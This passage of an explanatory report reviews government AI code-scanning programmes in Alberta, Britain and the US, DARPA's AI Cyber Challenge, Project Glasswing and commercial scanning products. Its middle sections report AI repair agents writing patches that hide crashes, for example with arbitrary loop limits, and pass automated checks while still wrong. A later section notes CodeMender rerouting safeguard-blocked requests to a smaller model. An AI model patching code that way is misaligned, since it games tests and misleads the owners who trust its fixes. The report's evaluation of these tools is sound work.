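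The announcement's other large figures are for replacing Alberta's systems, not scanning their code. The Government of Alberta's *Alberta sets North American standard for AI* (2026) estimates that modernising the province's technology in the traditional way would cost roughly two billion Canadian dollars and take more than a century. BetaKit mistakenly attached the two billion to a human-led review of the code, alongside the six-year estimate. In Info-Tech Research Group's interview *The Government AI Playbook That's Saving $2M a Week*, Janak Alford, the deputy minister in charge, similarly puts the cycle for modernising every system at around 130 years. The province's target of a 95 per cent reduction in time and cost is also for modernisation.

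The province also reports that its systems blocked an average of 189 million connection attempts a day in 2024–25, more than double the volume two years earlier. This figure measures traffic at the edge of the network and does not depend on how many serious flaws the code behind it contains.

The technical detail is in the Velocity White Papers, 21 free papers that the province published in July and presented to other governments and companies at a symposium later that month. Swensrude (2026), in *Province showcases AI approach at symposium*, reports an audience of 100 in the room and 600 online. The papers cover much more than security, and Cioran (2026), in *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government*, cites some on harnesses, staff training and measuring failure. The second paper, *The Cyber Imperative*, is the most relevant to an auditor. Cioran works for Info-Tech,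 an advisory firm that took part in the symposium, and the province's announcement quotes Cioran praising the papers, so that enthusiasm should be treated with some caution.

Cioran reports from that second paper that Alberta found most of its newly built applications failed basic standards of accessibility, security and quality, despite written standards and official oversight. A single scan of the old systems therefore looks inadequate, even though owners tend to see new code as the solution to the dangers of old code.

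The ministry responded by building checks into the development process. Its "red team" agent probes an application from outside, as an attacker might, and maps how someone could exploit a weakness. A "blue team" agent then compares the application's defences with an international security standard and writes a repair plan that lists the files to change. Other agents check the quality of the code and the clarity of the text that the public reads. Each pass covers roughly 95 security controls, but an application can meet all of them and still have a flaw that they don't cover.

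Alberta also has a similar bottleneck to Britain's. Cioran argues that once agents can build and check software quickly, the shortage is of people who can judge and take responsibility for what the agents produce. Alberta has run short of computing capacity as well. It expects to exceed its token agreements and cannot obtain infrastructure quickly enough.

### CISA's unannounced scans in the United States

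Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 21 April cited two sources who said that CISA, the US agency that advises others on software flaws, did not yet have access to the strongest model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre was reportedly trying it out.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects the most sensitive government networks, was already using Anthropic's model. Yet its parent, the Defense Department, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and was arguing in court that the company's tools threatened national security. It was unclear how the NSA used the model, but most organisations with access were scanning their own systems for exploitable flaws.

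That spring, CISA was also dealing with the loss of more than a third of its workforce and a proposal from President Trump to cut its budget by as much as $707 million. Axios could not establish whether these problems had delayed CISA's access to Mythos. Even if they had not, losing staff matters to any scanning programme because, according to both the British and Albertan accounts, skilled reviewers are the limiting factor.

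Less than three months later, CISA was using Mythos on federal code. Reuters reported this on 6 July, the day Alberta published its papers. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Deploys Anthropic’s Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code*, relays Reuters' account, in which three people familiar with the matter said the agency was running the model on federal code repositories to find vulnerabilities before criminals and foreign intelligence services did. CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team, which normally carries out security assessments and simulated attacks across the government, was doing the work. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA uses Anthropic AI to scan federal code for flaws*, describes it as a pilot.

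Two of the sources said the audits had already found many vulnerabilities, according to Paubox's *CISA turns to Anthropic's Mythos AI to hunt flaws in federal code*. CISA had not disclosed which agencies the audits covered or how severe the flaws were, and neither CISA nor Anthropic would comment on the record. A CISA representative told Reuters in June that he would see whether there was anything to share, then stopped replying.

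The trade articles by Paganini, Lagonsin and Paubox all rely on the same Reuters report, as does Asokan (2026), in *US National Cybersecurity Agency Using Anthropic’s Mythos For Bug Hunting*. Together they count as one piece of evidence, though a fairly good one, since three people described the programme and two of them described its results. In the Associated Press report on classified systems, an official also said that Mythos found vulnerabilities there. But CISA is mainly responsible for civilian agencies, so the official may well have been describing a different programme.

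An outsider can learn almost nothing from the phrase "large number". It could refer to candidates that the model reported in its first week or to flaws that CISA's testers had reproduced. Federal agencies run so much software that several thousand minor flaws would be unsurprising, but a few dozen critical ones could be alarming.

It is also unknown whether the scans cover supplier-owned code. The reports refer to "federal code repositories" and to source code in government systems, either of which could include programs that contractors wrote and the government now holds. Commercial products that agencies license are less likely to be included, because agencies seldom have their source code. Because the scope of the pilot is undisclosed, outsiders cannot tell how CISA handled the question of permission that the benefits authority faces with its payment module.

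### The three programmes compared

The table sets out what each government disclosed about its first reported scans.

| | United Kingdom | Alberta | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code covered | Public repositories of nine government organisations | All 3,400 repositories the province owns, 466 million lines | Federal repositories, not identified |
| Who ran it | Departmental teams, with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, NCSC and AI Security Institute | An internal team at the Ministry of Technology and Innovation | CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team |
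| Models | Several designs; one used Claude Skills | Claude Opus and Sonnet | Claude Mythos |
| Human checking | Experts reviewed anything important; one team checked every line by hand | Developers could verify each cited line; engineers approved every patch | Not disclosed |
| Published | 407 findings, three designs, one flaw in detail, token cost | Lines, repositories, agents, hours, the method in outline | Nothing official; sources spoke of a large number of flaws |
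| Missing | Repositories scanned, severity breakdown, false positives, lesser flaws fixed | Flaws reported, confirmed and fixed, in the two main announcements | Scope, severity, method, counts |

Of the three results, only Britain's counts anything like flaws, and only Alberta's covers a government's entire stock of code. The results cannot be combined numerically. Applying a British flaw rate to Alberta's lines of code would require a British line count, which is not public, and would treat freshly published code like a 25-year-old subsidy portal.

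The programmes also differ in how easily the flaws they find can be fixed. Alberta's ministry maintains the systems it scanned, so the people who found a flaw worked alongside those who could fix it, and the engineers who approved a patch knew the service. British departments mostly maintained the code they scanned. CISA is in a weaker position because it examines software that other agencies run. Its testers can confirm and report a flaw, but staff elsewhere have to understand the code, change it and deploy the new version. CISA's large number would be more reassuring if there were some sign of how many agencies had done so.

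Some secrecy is reasonable. Naming the agencies with the most unpatched flaws would help attackers choose targets, and the credentials leaked on GitHub had shown that CISA's own information could get out. But Britain published a total and described a critical flaw after fixing it, apparently without harm. CISA could have released comparable figures, such as the number of flaws confirmed and the share repaired, without identifying any system.

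This evidence is weakest on suppliers' code. Britain's first trial covered code that departments had chosen to publish, and Alberta's scan covered repositories that the province owns. Alberta stresses that the 16 applications due to replace 185 older ones in one ministry will be ones "the government owns outright", which suggests that ownership has been a difficulty before. The benefits authority could use Alberta as a rough model for its eligibility program. For the payment module, it would still have to negotiate with the supplier, and none of these governments has published an example of such a negotiation.

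## What DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge showed

None of the three governments could say what share of the flaws its scan had missed, because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains. The organisers of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025, avoided this problem by planting flaws in copies of real programs and counting how many the competing systems found and repaired without human help. The models in those systems are now several generations old, so the scores are a 2025 baseline that newer models have passed, but the rules and the later study of the patches are much less dated.

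### Why open-source C and Java

DARPA had run a similar contest, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Machines in it found, exploited and patched flaws by themselves, but only in simplified programs on an artificial computer system, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper on the AI Cyber Challenge. For the new contest, DARPA wanted software that people depend on. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2023) argued that most of the code that needs protection is open source and that volunteers often write it. Open-source code also suits a public contest because anyone can read it, as Woeste notes in *Hack to the Future*.

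ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, joined the challenge in March 2024 and added to the prize money. Its interest was in hospitals. Jennifer Roberts, an office director at ARPA-H, said in the podcast episode *DARPA's AIxCC* (2025) that a third of American hospitals are at risk of bankruptcy, so a cyberattack could be enough to close one.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) limits the contest to flaws in C and Java code, without explaining why. Both languages were reasonable choices, because much of the software underlying operating systems and networks is written in C, where memory errors are common, and many large organisations run Java. The organisers took their projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software, which handles both languages.

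### How the organisers planted flaws

The organisers inserted flaws into a copy of each project and never merged them into the public version. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the code of all seven finalist systems and the organisers' database. They report that most of the planted flaws were new, handmade variations on flaws that projects had already fixed. Reusing the old flaws would have been easier, but a model's training data might have included them.

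The scored part of the final had 63 planted flaws in 48 challenges, drawn from 24 projects ranging from a 16,000-line image library to Wireshark, a 4.9-million-line program for inspecting network traffic. Curl, which the benefits authority uses to fetch income records, appeared in five challenges with six planted flaws. In 16 of the challenges, a system had to search a whole program. In the other 32, it received a set of proposed changes and only had to find flaws that the changes had introduced or exposed, roughly as a maintainer does when reviewing a contribution.

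Some of the people who wrote *SoK* had competed, including members of the winning team, and others worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest. They therefore had unusually full data, but also some reason to judge the event favourably. *SoK* still describes failures openly, including the winner's.

### What a system had to submit, and how it scored

DARPA called each entry a cyber reasoning system, and its team could not touch it once a round began. Each challenge came with source code, a deadline, a standard way to build and run the program, and at least one test driver, which is a small program that passes data into one part of the software. Fuzzing specialists call this driver a harness, but it is different from the harness around a model. The system could submit four kinds of work.

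| Submission | Content | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Input data that reliably crashes the program through a test driver | 2 |
| Patch | A change to the C or Java source that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| Assessment | A verdict on whether a scanner's warning describes a real flaw | 1 |
| Bundle | A statement of which proof, patch and warning concern the same flaw | 7, or a loss of up to 7 if wrong |

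A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney, believed that plenty of people were already working on finding flaws automatically and far fewer on fixing them. The value of a proof, patch or assessment fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a patch submitted halfway through the allotted time earned at most 4.5 points.

To score, a patch had to apply cleanly, build and pass the program's functional tests. It also had to stop every crash that any team, or the organisers, had produced from the same flaw, so blocking only the input a system had found itself was not enough. The rules also banned repairs that merely hide a problem. In DARPA's example, a program releases the same piece of memory twice, and a system "fixes" it by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

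An accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for each challenge. If *r* is the share of a system's submissions that were accurate, the multiplier is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴. At 90 per cent accuracy a system loses almost nothing, at 50 per cent it loses about 6 per cent of its points, and at 20 per cent it loses about 41 per cent. The penalty stays light until most submissions are wrong, and an owner might want a harsher one, since every wrong patch takes up a reviewer's time.

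Teams also had to agree to release their systems under a recognised open-source licence before they could accept a prize or compete in the final (DARPA, 2024). This requirement covered any model a team had trained itself, including its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Teams could keep their training data private as long as the organisers could see it.

### The final results and the two sets of percentages

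In the August 2024 semifinal, about 40 systems together found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The top seven teams received $2 million each to improve their systems for a year. The scored final lasted about 143 hours, and each team could use up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits.

DARPA announced the results on 8 August 2025 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, down from two hours in the semifinal, and DARPA put the average cost of a successful task at about $152. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied patches for 11 of them. Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. The American security firm Trail of Bits came second, and Theori, a US and South Korean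 team, came third.

The same result has been reported with two sets of percentages. Carney's slides at the ceremony, shown in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, used 70 planted flaws as the total. DARPA later reviewed the count, settled on 63 and corrected its announcement.

| | Number | Share of 70 (first announced) | Share of 63 (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 54 | 77% | 86% |
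| Planted flaws patched | 43 | 61% | 68% |

The corrected figures replace the old ones, which still appear in press coverage such as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. DARPA's own podcast still gave the total number of flaws as 70 in September. The corrected announcement wrongly describes the 68 per cent as a share of the flaws "identified". The systems patched 43 of the 54 flaws they identified, which is 80 per cent, and 68 per cent of all 63.

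Both sets of figures combine seven systems, and an owner would probably run only one. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that its runner-up system found 28 flaws and patched 19, so it found at most 44 per cent of the flaws the organisers planted. Team Atlanta did better. It earned 79.6 points for proofs worth at most two points each, so it proved at least 40 flaws, including both planted and real ones.

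DARPA's figure of 54 million lines of code seems to count a project again each time it appeared in a challenge. The 24 scored projects contain just under ten million lines in total, according to the sizes that Zhang and colleagues list, and Wireshark alone appeared in seven challenges. The contest covered far less distinct code than Alberta's 466 million lines, although its systems examined that code more closely.

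### How many of the real flaws were real

The count of real flaws changed as people checked them. DARPA first reported 18 flaws, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste, of the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which handled the disclosures, gives 27. The security firm Ada Logics reproduced all 27 before anyone contacted a maintainer.

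Reproducing a crash did not settle whether it was a security flaw. The developers of Apache POI, a Java library for reading office documents, warn users to expect any type of error when it processes a file, so they don't consider such an error a vulnerability. Some maintainers had fixed the problem before they received the report, perhaps because the teams had already given the projects their test drivers, which found the same bugs. OSS-Fuzz had already found another flaw, which the project had not yet fixed. Woeste concludes that such systems should check a project's documentation before reporting anything. That seems right, and it would also help with inherited code if someone has documented what the program is supposed to tolerate.

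### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

All seven systems ran many fuzzers at once. Six teams had a language model read the code and write small scripts that produced well-formed starting inputs, to help the fuzzers get deeper into a program.

Five of the teams also used models more directly to look for flaws. Usually, a model and some rule-based scanners first picked out suspicious places in the code. An agent then tried to write an input that would trigger the suspected flaw, running the program and learning from each failure. The system passed the failed inputs to the fuzzers as new starting points. In three systems, the models also received reports of which code the fuzzers had reached.

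To find out how much the models contributed, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing alone on every planted flaw three times, for up to six hours per test driver. It found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. Java programs tend to expect highly structured input, which random changes usually spoil, and many of the Java flaws made a program hang or run out of memory instead of crashing cleanly.

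Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that fuzzing alone had missed. The researchers credit the models with most of this gain, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Models helped most when a challenge pointed to recent changes, or when an input had to meet a condition that a person could work out from the source code, such as following the format of a PDF form. No system found the flaws that lay behind several steps of encryption, where a model's small errors added up.

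The fuzzing ran on a fixed budget under laboratory conditions, so a longer run might have found more flaws. The researchers also did not remove one component at a time from the finalists' systems, which would have been a better way to measure what each contributed. The test is still good evidence for using both methods, at least for C, where fuzzing alone found three quarters of the flaws.

### Why the winner won

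Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points and Trail of Bits 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to reliability rather than better techniques. Atlanta's system kept working throughout the 143 hours, and several others did not.

Building Wireshark with all its test drivers took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crippled both the Trail of Bits and Theori systems partway through. In the system from Lacrosse, the last-placed team, the machine that assigned the work ran out of memory and crashed. After that, the system produced only proofs of a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, lost most of its points for patches because of a bug in its submission code. Atlanta's system failed silently on every Apache POI challenge, and the team was lucky not to lose more points as a result.

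Theori's system had more points than Trail of Bits' before the accuracy multiplier, but bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges cost it 16 points, and Trail of Bits took second place by 8.7 points. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied only standard fuzzing and a simple repair agent would have ranked in the top three.

The challenge suggests that a supplier's demonstration on one tidy program is weak evidence of how its tool will handle a very large program or one with an unusual build process. An owner commissioning an audit may also want to ask how the supplier would notice if the tool stopped working, because a crashed scan can look much like a clean result from outside.

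### How often the patches were wrong

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues gave two general repair agents all 63 planted flaws, along with proofs and crash reports. One agent was Claude Code, the tool that Alberta used, and the other was a simple agent from Team Atlanta. The researchers automatically checked whether each patched program still built, whether the crash was gone and whether the functional tests passed. Two experts then read the patches that passed these checks.

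The experts rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38 per cent) and 26 of the other agent's 57 (46 per cent). Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit on the number of repetitions. Others fixed one route to the flaw and missed another. A patch to an image library removed the crash but gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges, and no test checked for that. A few patches introduced new bugs.

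The best contest systems did better. Zhang and colleagues put the error rate at 16 per cent for Team Atlanta and 21 per cent for Trail of Bits. The more accurate systems generally tried each patch against several proofs, fuzzed the repaired program again or had a model criticise the patch. Shellphish, a university team, filtered its patches strictly and submitted fewer, but all those it submitted were accurate. Only 32 per cent of Theori's patches counted as accurate, and 23 per cent of those from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain. Those two figures probably exaggerate how bad the repairs were, because the rules also marked down duplicate patches and neither system filtered duplicates well.

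So even a carefully engineered system got roughly one patch in five or six wrong. The agents in the experiment ran on 2025 models, and newer models would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the problem persisted in the spring of 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Georgia Tech researchers from the winning team reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand and found 20 to 40 per cent of them wrong, although all had passed automated validation. Picking the best of several systems' patches helped, but a person still had to read them.

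### What the contest left untested

Every scored program came ready to build and test, a large advantage over most inherited code. The authority's eligibility program dates from 2006, and the staff who maintain it may have no automated tests, let alone test drivers. The organisers included five challenges without test drivers but did not score them. Zhang and colleagues say a future contest should examine, among other things, whether systems can write test drivers and cope with unfamiliar build arrangements. Small departures from the standard set-up broke some of the finalists' systems.

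Every team also had the full source code, so the results give an owner very little information about a module that a supplier delivers only in compiled form. DARPA's contest a decade earlier did use compiled programs.

DARPA's definition of a vulnerability excluded much of what goes wrong in public services. It counted only flaws that made a program crash when run through a test driver. These included more than memory errors, because detection tools can also halt a program when outside input makes it do something dangerous, such as run a stranger's command. But a missing identity check, like the one on the benefits site, causes no crash and would have earned no points. The site's pages were also written in PHP, which the contest did not cover.

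The contest also did not require a maintainer to accept a patch before it scored, or an owner to install it on a live service and find out what else it broke. The 45 minutes measure only how quickly a machine produced a candidate repair. An owner will usually spend far longer on the remaining steps.

### From contest to working tools

Four of the seven systems were public on the day of the results, and the rest followed within weeks. Kathleen Fisher, a DARPA office director, said on the agency's podcast that people could download the systems and start patching their software straight away. More than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and judged them largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The main problem was that the code depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis, the winning system,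 needed more than 20 virtual machines in that environment and could not be used on a new project without them.

Chin and colleagues come mostly from the winning team and were presenting their own remedy, so they had a motive to stress the problem. Their comparison shows that some teams had made versions that ran locally, and Trail of Bits had released one for laptops. By August 2026 Chin and colleagues were claiming only that most of the systems were largely unusable. But nobody disputes that the cloud environment disappeared, and a public body that read the 2025 announcement could easily have expected something closer to a finished product.

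Their remedy, OSS-CRS, runs one or more of the systems on an owner's own machines, within a spending limit, against any project set up for OSS-Fuzz. The team adapted Atlantis to it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took OSS-CRS into its working group on AI and machine-learning security. OpenSSF also formed a special interest group for cyber reasoning systems and now hosts a second system from the contest, FuzzingBrain.

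These tools have since found real flaws, according to the teams' own counts, which Woeste cites. FuzzingBrain found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. The 42-b3yond-6ug team found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten in other software. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. These figures are more useful to an owner than the contest's percentages because nobody had planted the flaws and the counts include maintainers' confirmations and fixes.

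PHP was among Team Atlanta's 16 projects. The team's results were public by April, six months before other researchers reported the two critical PHP flaws that had been in the code for decades. It is unclear from public accounts whether the system missed the flaws or never examined that part of PHP, but the episode is a reason not to treat a scan by a prize-winning system as proof that code is secure.

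DARPA does not appear to have held a successor contest in 2026. Instead, it put $1.4 million into adoption, paying finalists $10,000 at a time, up to $200,000 per team, as they introduced their systems into critical infrastructure software. Teams in a new contest would have stronger models than the finalists, who relied on models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview as a sign of how far models had advanced by early 2026. They expect stronger models to allow simpler systems, but argue that fuzzers and other conventional tools will still be needed to catch models' hallucinations.

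## What AI companies' scanning programmes and products offer

DARPA's finalists gave their systems away, but outsiders struggled to run them. AI companies offer something closer to a finished service, through either restricted programmes or commercial products. In a restricted programme, the company chooses organisations and lets their security teams work directly with a powerful model. With a commercial product, the customer submits code and gets back a list of findings, while the company keeps control of the model. The benefits authority is probably too small for the restricted programmes, but it could buy a product this month.

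### Project Glasswing and its partners

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it believed its model Mythos Preview could beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that other developers' models would soon catch up. It wanted the organisations behind widely used software to search their code first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access and usage credits.

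Anthropic expected partners to go beyond scanning source code by testing compiled programs without the source and simulating attacks on their own systems. Testing compiled programs would help an owner whose supplier delivers only compiled code, if the licence allowed it, but a product that only reads repositories can't do this testing.

The organisations that joined in June came from sectors such as power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic says many were vendors whose code governments and other bodies rely on. An owner can therefore benefit without joining if one of its suppliers is a partner and passes on the fixes. The benefits authority could ask its payment supplier whether it is a partner.

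Google has a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program, with more than 650 partners according to Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Under the conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks each applicant's security history, and partners may give access only to their internal security teams and must track how those teams use it. Partners may not share or sell access, so they can't give it to an outside tester they hire.

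### What the partners reported

Anthropic published the first results on 22 May 2026 in *Project Glasswing: An initial update*. After one month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Most had found hundreds each, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Cloudflare, which runs network services for a large share of the web, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them severe. Its team considered the model's false positive rate better than human testers', but the update gives no figure for either rate.

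Mozilla's result is firmer because Mozilla fixed the flaws it counted, and engineers rarely spend time fixing flaws that aren't real. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and repaired 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The model was not the only difference, since Mozilla's staff had also gained practice. In early May the severity of the 271 was still undisclosed, according to Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Of the 22 flaws found in the earlier test, 14 were of high severity.

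By October, Anthropic had reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from the partners between April and July, and 5,500 more from its own scans of open-source code. More than 33,000 of these, about a quarter, were rated high or critical. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic cautioned that the figures come from a survey of only some partners, so it expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher".

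That multiplier is much weaker evidence than the count. It relies on the assumption that the other partners found flaws at a similar rate, but partners with impressive results may have been more willing to answer a survey. "Verified" presumably means that each partner checked its own findings by its own standard. The total also does not show how many of the flaws the partners repaired.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, found evidence that attackers had exploited two of 300 publicly recorded vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Most of the 300 may have been of little use to attackers, or patches may have arrived before attackers could exploit them, which was the programme's aim.

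### What a buyer submits and gets back

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell a scanning product. The table summarises their terms, based on Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, OpenAI's *Codex Security* and Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview*, with some details from the companies' other pages.

| | Claude Security | Codex Security | CodeMender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can buy it | Customers on Claude Enterprise plans | Customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, Business and Pro plans | Google Cloud customers |
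| What the buyer submits | Access to repositories, up to eight in a project | Access to GitHub repositories | Selected files and excerpts, sent by a program on the buyer's machine |
| What comes back | Findings with severity, evidence, a likely attack and a suggested fix | Findings that the tool has tried to reproduce, with proposed patches | Findings, attempted exploits and tested patches |
| Who approves changes | The buyer's staff | The buyer's staff | The buyer's staff |
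| Code the buyer does not own | Barred, apart from open-source code inside the buyer's own codebase | Allowed with permission to assess it | Google advertises the tool for third-party software too |

Anthropic doesn't give Claude Security's customers direct access to the Mythos model behind it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can steer the model towards an attack. A customer who receives only a finding or a patch has much less opportunity to do this. Since August, the main difference between a Glasswing partner and an ordinary customer has therefore been control over the model rather than its strength.

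The products check their findings in different ways. In Claude Security, the model re-examines each result and tries to disprove it. Codex Security tries to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment. CodeMender builds the program and attempts an exploit in a sandbox on the buyer's side. Reproducing a flaw is better evidence than a second reading, but it only works if the program builds, which a 2006 eligibility program may not do.

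Claude Security's list of finding types includes a web address that returns someone else's order, which is the same kind of fault as the benefits site's missing identity check. Identifying such faults requires information about who should see what. Claude Security and Codex Security both write a threat model, a description of likely attackers, their routes in and the data worth protecting, which the customer can edit. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's version can miss how the customer uses the system, because Claude writes it from the code. The authority would have to add its own rules, such as whether a caseworker may open files from another district, and writing them down may be the most useful preparation it can do.

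Connecting code to these services can itself be a risk. Codex Security's cloud version needs GitHub, and OpenAI suggests that customers who don't already use GitHub's cloud service begin with lower-risk repositories. Claude Security also accepts other servers, but they must allow connections from Anthropic. An authority that keeps its old code on an internal machine would have to allow outside connections to it or move the code. OpenAI's tools can also post findings on a proposed code change in GitHub, and OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak* warns that such findings are as visible as the change. In a public repository, anyone could read about an unpatched flaw.

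CodeMender avoids uploading the whole repository, but Google has made conflicting statements about storage. In July, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026) promised "zero retention of source code data" in *Now in preview*. The later documentation allows Google to keep session data, including code excerpts, for up to seven days, although customers can delete it sooner and no Google engineer may read it. Claude Security does not offer zero retention.

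If a safeguard in one of Google's two strongest general models blocks a request, CodeMender automatically retries it on a smaller model, so a buyer who selected Gemini 4 Argon may get some of the checking from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud publishes no formal evaluations by programming language. The default list of languages includes PHP but not COBOL, which still runs many old government systems. Customers can add other languages, with less assurance about the results.

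### Scanning code that the buyer does not own

The full terms of Claude Security exclude the payment module, which the "code you own" wording had left in doubt. Customers may scan only code that they own and have all the necessary rights to scan, and they may not scan code that they license from third parties. Under the rule as written, the supplier's consent would not be enough, because the authority still would not own the code.

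Open-source projects inside the customer's own codebase appear to be exempt, so the authority's copies of PHP and curl should be acceptable. The eligibility program is a less obvious problem, because if the contractor never transferred the copyright before closing, the authority doesn't own the program, however long it has maintained it. Anthropic seems unlikely to pursue a housing office over this, but a public body should get a written answer before paying for the scan.

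Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs the scan inside Claude Code, in the customer's own environment. Its looser rule lets customers scan code that they own or have permission to test. The plugin uses whichever models the customer's account offers, so the authority might have to scan the payment module with a weaker model than it used on everything else. OpenAI's command-line tool has a similar rule about permission. Google says CodeMender can analyse third-party software, but that doesn't give the buyer any rights that the supplier's licence withholds.

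An owner that can't submit a module under any of these terms can ask the supplier to scan it, because the supplier holds the rights to the code, has the full source and can buy the same products.

### Tests of the tools on the same code

There does not appear to be an independent test of all three hosted products on the same private code, which would be the most useful evidence for a buyer. Two studies from October 2026 come close, but they mostly test related tools from the same companies.

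For *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), Yang, Yang and colleagues collected 265 past code changes, nearly all of which had introduced a real vulnerability into one of nine large C, C++ or Rust projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. The researchers, most at the University of Illinois, gave each AI agent the change, the programmer's message and the whole repository, but no description of the flaw. An agent earned credit only if it correctly explained the cause.

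The eight models found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol ranked highest, but the top four, which included the Chinese model GLM 5.3, were statistically tied. There were 23 flaws that no model found. In 68 per cent of the misses, the agent flagged a file containing the flaw but described the wrong fault. A programmer who fixed the reported fault could leave the real flaw in place, and a looser test would have counted the report as a success.

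The researchers also tested two companies' security harnesses by running the same model with and without each one. With OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, the model found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws, mostly because the plugin reported nothing on some tasks. With Anthropic's reference harness, it found 7.7 points more on the tasks the harness completed, but the harness cost more and produced more reports to read. Owners who are short of reviewers may prefer the plugin because it produces fewer reports. The researchers ran the plugin only as a static scan of each change, so the result may not hold for OpenAI's cloud product, which also tries to reproduce flaws.

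A Claude model graded the agents' reports. When it disagreed with a second Claude model, a manual check supported the grader in 21 of 25 cases, but Yang and colleagues do not claim to know its overall accuracy. The test also covers newly changed code, so an agent has a good idea of where to look, unlike an owner scanning a program from 2006.

*How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers software more like the benefits site: 20 open-source web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities, though none is written mainly in PHP. SAST is the industry's abbreviation for static analysis. All five authors work for Snyk, which sells the rule-based scanner that ranked first in the study. To earn credit, a tool usually had to identify, to within two lines, both where the attacker's data enters and where it does harm.

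Snyk's scanner matched 89 of the flaws and Claude Code's built-in security review, running Opus 5, matched 85, a gap the study considers too small to distinguish from chance. Together the two matched 101, as many as all seven directly comparable set-ups combined. Snyk's scanner took 8 minutes for all 20 applications, while the AI tools took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. Snyk also reports at least seven real flaws that AI tools found and its own scanner missed, which makes its case for using both methods more believable.

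Codex Security matched only 34 to 45 of the flaws, depending on the model, but much of the shortfall comes from the scoring rule, which required a warning within two lines of the flaw. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it found the right file for 80 flaws but often pointed to a line several lines above the dangerous one. A ten-line limit would have raised its score from 34 to 71. A developer could probably still use a warning eight lines off, so the lower score understates how useful the tool is in practice. Sol also cost 35 times as much as the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna and matched 11 fewer flaws under the two-line rule.

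The harness limited what some models could find. Claude Code's review ignores one class of flaw by design and reports two others only when it is extremely confident. It matched 9 of the 20 flaws in those classes, while the same model with a plain audit prompt matched 16, although that run covered only 19 of the 20 applications. DeepSec, another AI scanner, used fixed rules to choose files before its model started, and for 52 of the 108 flaws it discarded every relevant file. Alberta's scan also began with a rules engine and may have missed flaws in the same way.

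Each tool ran once on each application, so the study can't show how much results vary between runs. Anthropic says two scans of the same code can differ because the agent adapts its analysis each time. Endor Labs, a competitor, argues that Claude and Codex explore only a small part of a large codebase on each run, and that this part changes from run to run.

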